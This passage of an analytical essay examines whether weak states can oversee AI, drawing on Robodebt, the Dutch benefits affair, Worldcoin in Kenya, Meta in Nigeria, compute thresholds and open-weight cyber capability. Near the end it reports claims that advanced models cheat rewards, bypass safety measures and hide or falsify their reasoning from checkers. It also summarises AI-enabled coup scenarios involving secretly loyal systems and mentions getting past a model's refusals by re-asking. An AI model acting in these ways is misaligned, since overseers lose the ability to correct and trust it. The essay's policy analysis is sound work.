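High-income countries have roughly a sixth of the world's people but had more than ten times as many disclosed incidents per person as developing countries. This strongly supports the view that attackers prefer rich targets. Some of the difference is due to reporting, since Vergara Cobos's book estimates that over 40% of incidents worldwide go unreported, and companies in developing countries often have no duty to disclose them. But reporting alone could explain a difference this large only if the share of incidents disclosed in developing countries were less than a tenth of the share disclosed in rich ones.

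The trends support the argument about weak institutions more strongly. Disclosed incidents grew by an average of 37% a year in upper-middle-income countries, 22% in high-income countries and 17% in lower-middle-income ones. The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* instead groups countries by the strength of their national cybersecurity, and reports that incidents grew 3.1-fold between 2014 and 2023 where it was weak and twofold where it was stronger.

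The book's worldwide growth rate of 21% a year would compound to more than a fivefold increase over nine years, which is impossible if neither group of countries grew by more than a factor of 3.1. The 21% may be a simple average of yearly changes that swung widely. Countries with weak cybersecurity may also have gone online faster, which would give attackers more targets even if defences made no difference.

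National cybersecurity scores have the same problem as the AI governance indexes. Vergara Cobos takes her protection scores from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. The index rates countries' commitments, such as laws, strategies and national incident response teams. Half of the economies in her comparison score above 81 out of 100.

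Loss estimates suggest that cyberattacks burden poorer economies. In an interview with Active Cyber (2025), Vergara Cobos said that developing countries' rising exposure was associated with annual losses of 0.2% to 0.6% of national income per person. In her book, she estimates that a developing country that cut its major incidents from about 50 to 7 over the decade could raise its GDP per person by 1.5%. Both figures are based on statistical associations, and a government that prevents cyberattacks probably does other things well too. The incident data end in 2023, so they can't show where AI-assisted attacks have done the most harm.

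### Fewer targets and poorer victims

The obvious objection is that a state with few computers offers little to attack, and that criminals would prefer a bank in Tokyo to a ministry in Malawi. Vergara Cobos's figures support both points, since the United States and the United Kingdom are among the most exposed countries. Paper records can also be a defence. They kept Costa Rica's clinics running, and a tax office that has never gone online can't lose its files to a remote attacker.

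The second part of the objection depends on what an attack costs. A criminal who wants money will attack if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and c is the cost of an attempt. The values below are invented.

| Target | p | V | Expected gain | Profit if c = $20,000 | Profit if c = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended bank | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $39,000 |
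| Poorly defended ministry | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |

When each attack takes a lot of work, a poorly defended ministry is safe because it isn't worth robbing. Once AI reduces that work, a bank is still the better target, but an attacker who can run many attempts at once can target both, so the ministry loses that protection. The change may be smaller in practice, because criminals still need people to negotiate ransoms and move money.

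In about 59% of disclosed incidents in developing countries, the attackers' main motive was something other than money, mostly protest or political espionage. The value of a ministry's files to a spy or an activist has little to do with the country's income.

Fast digitisation can remove the protection that comes from having few targets. In 2025 an attack on Morocco's social security fund leaked the personal and financial details of nearly two million people, according to the World Bank. A single fund or tax authority may hold records on most of the working population, so even a country with few computers can have one database whose breach would be disastrous.

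Vergara Cobos suggests that some middle-income countries may face the highest risk relative to their defences. This seems more plausible than risk rising steadily as countries get poorer. Mexico and Costa Rica had both moved enough government services online to make an attack worthwhile. A poorer government that still keeps its tax or welfare records on paper would be safest hiring people to protect a database before building one.

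## Is the cause a lack of capacity, or of will and money?

According to Premise 2, whether anybody corrects an AI system's errors depends on the capability gap. A critic can reply that many overseers could do the job but don't, because they don't want to or because nobody pays them to. If so, strong states should sometimes fail badly with simple software and weak states should sometimes stop powerful companies, and both have happened.

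### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The department took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

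Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year, which a spreadsheet can do, gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Anyone whose work was seasonal or casual could get a debt this way.

According to *Accountability and justice*, the department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

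Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers at the social services department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. By the end of 2016, public criticism was heavy. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunal members struck down averaging in numerous individual cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. The government kept averaging until November 2019, when the Federal Court was about to rule against it. It then agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Royal Commission heard evidence that officials ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

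The department had the skill to see what was wrong, all the records, and full power to stop Robodebt. By the definition used so far, it had almost no capability gap, since the gap counts only what an overseer would miss or fail to fix while doing its best. A defender of premise 2 could answer that the real overseer was the tribunal, which did have a gap because each of its decisions settled only the case before it. The tribunal was limited in that way, but the same defense would fit nearly any failure, since somebody who noticed the problem almost always lacked the power to end it. The premise is testable only if we name the overseer before looking at the outcome, and for Robodebt the obvious choice is the department that ran it and the ministers in charge.

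### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 or more parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs sometimes had to repay a whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to pick which applications staff should check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

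Here too, people inside the government knew about the problem. In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote a memo warning that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families the same year. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The Dutch case is less clear-cut evidence about AI than Robodebt is. The model chose whom to check, but officials demanded the repayments under a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The Dutch case is also less purely a failure of will, because staff could see an application's high score but not the reason for it, so they had little basis for questioning it.

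Both affairs are well documented partly because they happened in rich democracies. Australia's Royal Commission had a budget of about A$30 million, heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Without an inquiry like that, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether officials had failed to understand averaging or had ignored people who did. Few poorer countries could afford one, so some of what looks like incapacity there may be neglect that nobody has investigated.

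### Adding willingness to the formula

The worked example of two offices left out willingness. One can add it as a factor m, the share of correctable errors that an office chooses to correct, so that the errors left each month are

N × e × (1 − r × d × c × m).

In the example, the strong office corrected 720 of its 2,000 errors and the weak one corrected 25, both with m = 1. If the strong office's m fell to about 3.5%, it would also correct only 25. Capacity sets the most an office can correct. An unwilling enough office can waste nearly all of its capacity, but willingness cannot raise the weak office's total above 25.

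So premise 2 needs amending. Whether somebody corrects an error depends on both the capability gap and whether the overseer wants to act. The two are connected, since an office that never finds out about its errors has little reason to want to fix them.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are human. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, is based in the United States. Kenyans who agreed to a scan received tokens worth about $50. Fortune (2023) reported that over 350,000 Kenyans had signed up when the country's interior ministry halted the project on 2 August 2023.

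People often cite this as a case of a small regulator stopping a large firm, but the regulator had tried for over a year and failed. The judgment in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) sets out the dealings that Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had with the company:

- In March 2022 the office discovered that the company was collecting sensitive data in Kenya and sending it abroad.
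- In June 2022 it told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it gave a clear legal basis. The company stopped scanning but refused to block its app.
- On 14 September 2022 the company's lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The 60 days were over by then, but the office had still not accepted its legal basis, and the court later called this "utter defiance".
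- The next day, the office issued a certificate registering the company's German arm as a data controller. It registered the US company in April 2023.
- On 30 May 2023 it ordered both to stop collecting the data at once. The large public sign-up came that July.

The office noticed the problem 17 months before anyone stopped it, and it judged the legal questions much as the High Court eventually did. It lacked either power or the willingness to use the power it had. Registering a company isn't the same as approving what it does, but issuing the certificate the day after such a letter doesn't suggest much determination. The interior ministry, which had far more power, then acted within days of the crowds gathering.

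The office is not rich. In the year to June 2025 it had 860.3 million shillings, or about $6.7 million, and dealt with 2,071 complaints, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. It carried out 46 audits and inspections, four short of its target, partly because some private organisations could not afford the accredited auditors. The Star (2024), a Kenyan newspaper, reported on a study that found that the office's budget was well below those of its counterparts abroad.

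Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and four other organisations got the data deleted by going to court. In May 2025 the court ruled that the collection was unlawful, partly because the tokens had induced people to consent, and ordered the companies to erase the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

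Few wealthier countries can match this success, but it has a limit. The company had described the first phase of the project as a field test or machine-learning phase. The court's order covered the scans but not any model trained on them, which would be much harder for a regulator to check.

### Nigeria and Meta

In July 2024 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users' data. A tribunal upheld the commission on nearly every contested point in April 2025, according to the FCCPC's *Violations* (2025). The dispute concerned data practices in general, so it bears on AI only indirectly.

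Meta then told the appeals court that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement, as Dawn reported. The commission replied that Meta had paid fines elsewhere without threatening to leave, according to Nairametrics (2025). The Nigerian fine was about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. The accompanying orders to change its practices probably worried Meta more.

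In September 2026, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement of the case, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). Other Nigerian actions against the company have had mixed results.

| Who acted | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and consumer commission | $220 million | Upheld in April 2025; settlement talks in September 2026 |
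| Data protection commission | $32.8 million | Written off in an October 2025 settlement |
| Advertising regulator | 60 billion naira | Struck down by a court in June 2026 |
| Privacy lawsuit in Lagos | $100,000 | Won in September 2026 |

The data protection commission had investigated Meta for about 17 months. It dropped the fine in return for a promise of ethical conduct and payment of its legal fees, according to allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*. The advertising regulator lost because it had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). That agency seems to have had the will to act but not enough legal skill. In the Lagos case, the judge held that a contract with users gave Meta no legal basis for profiling them to target advertising,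 and gave the company eight weeks to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

Nigerian agencies have therefore been willing to take on one of the world's largest companies, but they have issued more rulings than they have collected payments. Wealthy countries can also fail to collect, as Italy's unpaid fine on Clearview AI shows. Bargaining power seems to matter more. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a country that hosts none of a provider's computers and makes up little of its market may have nobody it can effectively hold to account. Nigeria has some bargaining power because Meta wants to keep its tens of millions of users there.

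### Stopping a system without understanding it

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The governments didn't need to know how the model worked, because the images were public, the owner was known, and internet providers could carry out the order. All three restored access within weeks, after the company promised changes.

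Lifting a block is the harder decision, because deciding well means judging whether the company's fix works, including against people who try to get round it. That takes testing, and a government without testers has to rely on the company's word or wait for another scandal to show that the fix failed.

Senegal's refusal to allow facial recognition in the workplace came about differently. Its data protection law requires organisations to get permission before processing biometric data, so applicants have to tell the authority about their systems and it doesn't have to find them itself. The authority can refuse because the purpose doesn't justify the intrusion, without testing the software's accuracy. This suits a small office well, as long as employers apply.

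The power to halt a system is therefore valuable but crude. It suits cases where the use itself is unacceptable or the harm is obvious. It is much less useful for a system like Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital software, where the right response was to recalibrate the model and keep it running.

### Rost's ratings

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* offers a way to compare power with understanding across institutions. Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions:

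- **Legitimacy:** those affected could accept the public reasons for decisions.
- **Accountability:** an independent body gets information, hears explanations and can impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** outsiders can correct or halt the system.
- **Non-domination:** affected people can effectively challenge decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** the right level of government has the authority.
- **Resilience:** oversight survives the failure of one part.

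| Dimension | Criminal sentencing tools | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
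| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The columns run left to right from the smallest capability gap between system and overseer to the largest, but corrigibility does not follow that order. The FDA does best because the law lets it recall devices. The UK institute does worst because it has no legal power, even though its staff probably understand AI better than any other overseer in the table. Rost concludes that corrigibility and resilience depend mainly on good institutional design, while legitimacy and non-domination also require someone to follow the system's reasoning.

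Rost's rating of the voluntary commitments as "strained" on corrigibility is questionable. On his scale, corrigibility is "failing" if no outside mechanism can correct or halt the system, which describes the voluntary commitments. He chose "strained" because companies can correct their own models, but he concedes that a reviewer could reasonably choose "failing".

A larger problem, as Rost admits, is that he can't tell whether capability or institutional design explains why the ratings tend to get worse towards the right of the table. Ordering the institutions by age would fit the ratings about as well, since the FDA has been a regulator since 1906 and the voluntary commitments date from 2023. He adds that without those commitments, four cases would not support even a hypothesis.

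The last two columns offer a partial test. The UK institute and the voluntary commitments deal with many of the same models, so capability is roughly equal. Yet accountability is rated adequate in one column and failing in the other, and legitimacy and non-domination also differ. If the ratings are right, design must explain most of that difference, but one person made all the ratings.

An institution's design also depends largely on will and money. Congress gave the FDA its recall powers, while the UK Parliament has not given its institute any. The FDA's one weak rating is partly due to a decision to cut its workforce by about 15%.

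### Is it really a funding problem?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard make the most direct case against capacity as the root cause. They argue that oversight is missing in the Global South because nobody with power over AI systems is required to examine them or pays others to do so, and that "capacity follows funded demand". An estimated $350 million to $600 million a year goes to AI for development, mostly from about a dozen institutions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's environmental and social rules for its lending do not mention AI.

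Their best evidence comes from medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began to require researchers to register trials before publication, and registrations on the main US site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% after it. A requirement with consequences clearly changed what researchers did, but medicine already had thousands of people who could run a trial, so this is weaker evidence that a requirement creates skills where few exist. Their example of US securities law is more relevant, because they credit it with creating the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s.

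New York's hiring law is evidence against a simple version of the thesis. It required audits that employers could afford, but few published one, and the department enforcing the law missed most of the apparent problems. An audit requirement also needs an enforcer who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

Brazil fits the funding thesis well. By Galdon Clavell and Magaard's figures, its $4.25 billion national AI plan sets aside less than half of one percent for oversight, or at most about $4 million a year over five years. That is less than Kenya's data protection office spends, although Brazil has other regulators with their own budgets. Given the size of the plan, the government could afford to spend more on oversight.

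The same paper nevertheless has a section titled "State capacity as the binding constraint", in which Galdon Clavell and Magaard call institutional weakness the hardest constraint they meet. This is compatible with the claim that capacity isn't the root problem if one separates two kinds of capacity. One is the ability to evaluate a system, which a funder can buy fairly quickly. Galdon Clavell and Magaard did all of their audits with small teams and modest budgets. The other is the ability to act on the findings, which takes caseworkers, budgets, procedures and officials with the authority to change things, none of which an audit grant provides.

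Their own record includes a case where money for evaluation was not enough. A funder prompted the audit of the child-welfare model, and the auditors found serious faults, but six years later nobody outside the government can say whether it fixed any of them. The obstacle may have been will, since the institutions kept the report to themselves, or it may have been a shortage of people to do the work. The thesis explains well why so few audits exist, but it is much weaker on what happens after one.

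The disagreement is also partly about words. Here, a regulator's budget counts as part of its capacity, so a regulator without money lacks capacity by definition. It is more useful to ask whether the government could have funded it. Brazil's government could have, but this is less clear for Rwanda, which had raised only a small part of the money its AI policy needed.

### Hidden systems

The successes against Worldcoin and Grok are limited evidence about weak overseers in general, because both cases were publicly visible and officials could name the product and its owner. Worldcoin had at least 18 scanning sites in Kenya, where anyone could see the queues, and Grok's images spread on a public social network.

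Telangana's ration software, by contrast, ran for years before outsiders understood it, and researchers who listed public-sector algorithms in Latin America often couldn't tell who ran them. Even a determined regulator can't ban a system it doesn't know about.

Ownership also matters. In Australia and the Netherlands the state was checking itself, and stopping meant admitting that debts were unlawful and paying people back. In Kenya and Indonesia the operator was a foreign company, which governments usually find easier to be strict with. This may explain the delays better than capacity does, because Australia took about three years to stop a scheme after heavy public criticism, while Indonesia blocked Grok within weeks. But courts have sometimes halted government systems too, including the facial recognition network in Buenos Aires, once somebody had uncovered the facts.

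Even a known government system can be hard to switch off if a service depends on it. Australia could drop income averaging without leaving anyone unpaid, because it only produced debts. Telangana uses its software to decide who gets subsidised food, so a court that banned it would have to say how the state should check millions of households instead. The Supreme Court of India's answer was to send officials into the field, and the state then had to find the staff to do it.

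## Are the most capable models the greater danger?

The software behind the failures in Telangana, Michigan and Australia was far simpler than the best AI of its day, and none of it could have killed a million people. People who worry mainly about catastrophe can therefore accept that weak institutions make bad decisions with bad software and still think governments should spend most of their effort on frontier models.

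### The case for starting with frontier models

Welfare software such as Samagra Vedika can keep eligible families from getting their rice. A model that could help someone design a virus might do more harm in one failure than welfare software does in decades, and much of that harm would be irreversible.

Even a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a frequent, smaller harm. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 100 million deaths. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, it would be 10. Nobody knows how to measure probabilities this small, so the calculation can justify an enormous effort or very little, depending on the probability assumed.

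There are also few frontier developers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a demanding science benchmark. A regulator can track three companies much more easily than it can track every agency that runs an algorithm.

Safeguards applied by AI developers can also protect countries that have none of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the accounts of the attacker in Mexico, which gave the country some protection at no cost, although it came late.

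### Thresholds in law

Some laws follow this view by placing special duties on the developers of the most capable models. The EU AI Act does so for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and developers can argue that a model above it should not qualify. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

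California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework with capability thresholds, the points at which they would consider a model able to contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

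Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates compute for some models and combines many benchmarks into a single capability score.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
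| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Kimi K2.5 falls below both the European and Californian lines, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above the European one. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so GPT-5 may belong on the other side of California's line. Newer open-weight models may also have crossed the European line.

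Neither threshold would cover Samagra Vedika or Robodebt. Robodebt raised a little over US$1 billion in unlawful debts, but through simple arithmetic and hundreds of thousands of separate demands. The EU act also has rules based on a system's purpose, which cover welfare and hiring software regardless of training compute. So the objection in premise 4 to rules aimed only at the most capable models applies to SB 53 more than to the EU act. Even so, the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, while those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

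Government AI safety institutes have similar priorities to SB 53. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously, what they know about chemistry and biology, and how well their safeguards hold up. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, assessed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, mathematics, software engineering and science. These tests measure absolute capability. Estimating a capability gap would also require testing the overseer, which neither institute's programme includes.

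### Adapting to what spreads

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting what models can do will not be enough, because capabilities become cheaper and spread. They divide the path from a new capability to the final damage into five steps and describe what people can do just before each one. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails, steals files from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state.

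| Step | What can come before it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Development: somebody builds the capability | Change what developers build | The developer trains its model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion: people gain access to it | Limit who gets access, and on what terms | The developer bans customers who break its rules |
| Use: somebody uses it in a way that could do harm | Avoidance | Companies make staff names and contact details harder to find |
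| Initial harm: the attempt succeeds | Defence | Staff learn to spot the emails, and few of them can open sensitive files |
| Impact: further damage follows | Remedy | Decoy documents mislead whoever buys the files |

The measures in the first two rows change the capability or its spread. Bernardi and colleagues call the other three adaptation, which reduces the damage from whatever capabilities people already have. They compare this to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. One of their remedies for election manipulation is to hold the vote again, as Romania's Constitutional Court required in 2024.

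To adapt, a society repeatedly identifies and assesses a risk, compares possible responses, then carries one out and measures whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience".

They expect limits on capability to weaken mainly because training is getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. Mosaic was selling a service, so the true rate may be slower, but 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

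Lawmakers can keep a threshold fixed or raise it as the frontier advances, and both options have drawbacks. A fixed threshold eventually covers small firms and perhaps individuals, whom no government could easily supervise. A rising threshold covers only a few companies at a time, and Bernardi and colleagues think supervising them may remain feasible. But it stops covering models that were recently at the frontier, which are the ones weak defenders are about to face.

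Safeguards fail in other ways. Some developers leave them out, small teams can remove them cheaply from an open-weight model, and models leak. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta first shared it with selected researchers. Limits on models can also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to people fighting a disease.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on capability, and they don't estimate how much harm it could prevent. They acknowledge that it depends on institutions with enough money and technical skill, both of which are scarce in weak states. Their argument supports the view that overseers matter, but it also gives weak states a strong reason to want limits on capability, because a country that can't defend itself or repair the damage gains more from delaying the spread of a dangerous model than a country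 that can.

### How long the delay lasts

Nobody can recall a model's files once a developer publishes them, so the lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones is a rough measure of this delay. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 (released in June) did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 (February), and about as well on long simulated attacks as Opus 4.5 (the previous November).

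The latest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Barry's earlier *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a different index.

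Estimates for AI in general vary more. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

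A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that an earlier version, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% overall when the British and American institutes tested it in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Closed models had made some unusually large jumps that spring. Although open-weight models were only months behind, an attacker with access to the best closed models would have had a big advantage during that time.

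The open models are also cheap to use. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. It sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security tools, so they are a poor model of a large bank's network, but perhaps a fair model of a neglected ministry's.

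Even if no one uses frontier models against a weak state, it can expect to face nearly the same capabilities about half a year later, in a form that no developer can switch off. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but half a year is very short for an office that may need several years to build up its skills.

Slow updates make this worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If attackers can exploit a flaw before the update arrives, an office that installs updates months late is exposed for far longer.

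Holding back frontier models might lengthen the delay before other models catch up. Developers can train a cheaper model partly on a stronger one's answers, so a closed model that is never sold is harder to imitate. Developers of open-weight models can also delay release. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

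### Whether harm stays in weak states

Some of this harm crosses borders, so it is a problem for rich countries too. The Nigerian romance fraudsters, for example, had victims abroad.

It is harder to show that AI companies seek out places with weak regulators. Worldcoin described its early work in Kenya and elsewhere as a field test and sent Kenyans' data abroad, which is consistent with the idea. But the company also scanned irises in rich countries, and the Kenyan judgment does not establish that it chose Kenya for its weak enforcement. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks many governments in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules. That gives them a motive to be lenient, but it does not show that companies have moved there as a result.

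A permissive country can also have a strong state. China has a very capable state, and its developers release most of the leading open-weight models. Chatham House argues that the US sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty and that China will not let outsiders inspect its models. If so, more risk probably passes from strong states to weak ones than the other way. Strong states are exposed too, since attackers have already used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, which is not weak.

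Seizures of power are the most serious way in which harm could spread, and so far they are only a scenario. Forethought describes three developments that could let a few people, or even one, take over a country:

- **Loyal AI staff.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer builds systems that appear to serve the state but take orders from someone else.
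- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps the best AI for strategy, weapons design or hacking to itself.

Armed forces or other elites using force staged more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Very few took place in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. An army of machines would remove that protection. Forethought is therefore most concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, rather than weak democracies. It warns that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually affect the whole world.

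Some governments have harsh laws but too few people to apply them. In Mann's terms, they have despotic power without much infrastructural power. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour could let them watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. A shortage of staff sometimes protects citizens from their own state, and in those cases AI that strengthens a weak institution would make it more dangerous.

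Forethought stresses that all three developments need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but three of Forethought's four military scenarios also require armed forces to deploy autonomous systems widely, and no country has turned its army over to such systems. Facial recognition in Buenos Aires is a modest documented example of the surveillance part, though it involved no coup and the courts stopped it.

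### Whether strong overseers are outmatched too

Chatham House compares regulators' funding with AI companies' spending. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which the think tank reckons is less than a major AI company spends in a week. The EU act came with €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is estimated at $527 billion. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of that capital pays for data centres, and inspectors don't need to match the companies' data centres. The stronger point is that regulators struggle to hire people who could test a frontier model and usually depend on the developer for access.

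AI developers have money, staff and complete access to their models, yet some of their employees think the companies are losing control. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

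The sources gave two technical reasons to think the most capable models are the greater danger. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at collecting the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's reasoning before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who check it, which Rost would call adversarial opacity.

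The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so readers can't judge how serious the failures were. But the sources have unusually good access, and according to Mills, unreleased models have already caused some serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company.

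The overseers' willingness to act matters here as well as their capacity. Some employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety, and a company that can't control a model can still decide not to build it. But if the employees are right about the technical problem, these overseers have staff, access and power but lack an understanding that nobody they could hire has yet.

### What is left of the contrast

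A strong overseer has less of an advantage over a weak one when nobody can control the model. In the worked example of two offices, the strong office did better partly because its reviewers recognised 80% of the bad decisions they saw. If a model could hide nearly all of its bad decisions, even the strong office would correct almost nothing.

Strong states would still be better placed to limit the damage and recover from it, which Bernardi and colleagues would count as defence and remedy. A few of them, above all the US and China, also have legal authority over the companies that build the models. Britain is a strong state by most measures but has little of that authority, and Kenya has almost none.

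A more powerful model in California doesn't change how many errors either office corrects, so the contrast is as large as before for ordinary software. Weak states therefore have both problems, while strong states can handle much of the first if they choose to.

The two views are mostly compatible. Frontier models can be the greatest danger to the world as a whole while a matching program is the greatest danger to a family in Hyderabad this year. Limits at the source give everyone time, which they can use to adapt. The first half of premise 4, that systems well below the frontier can be dangerous where oversight is weak, holds whatever happens at the frontier.

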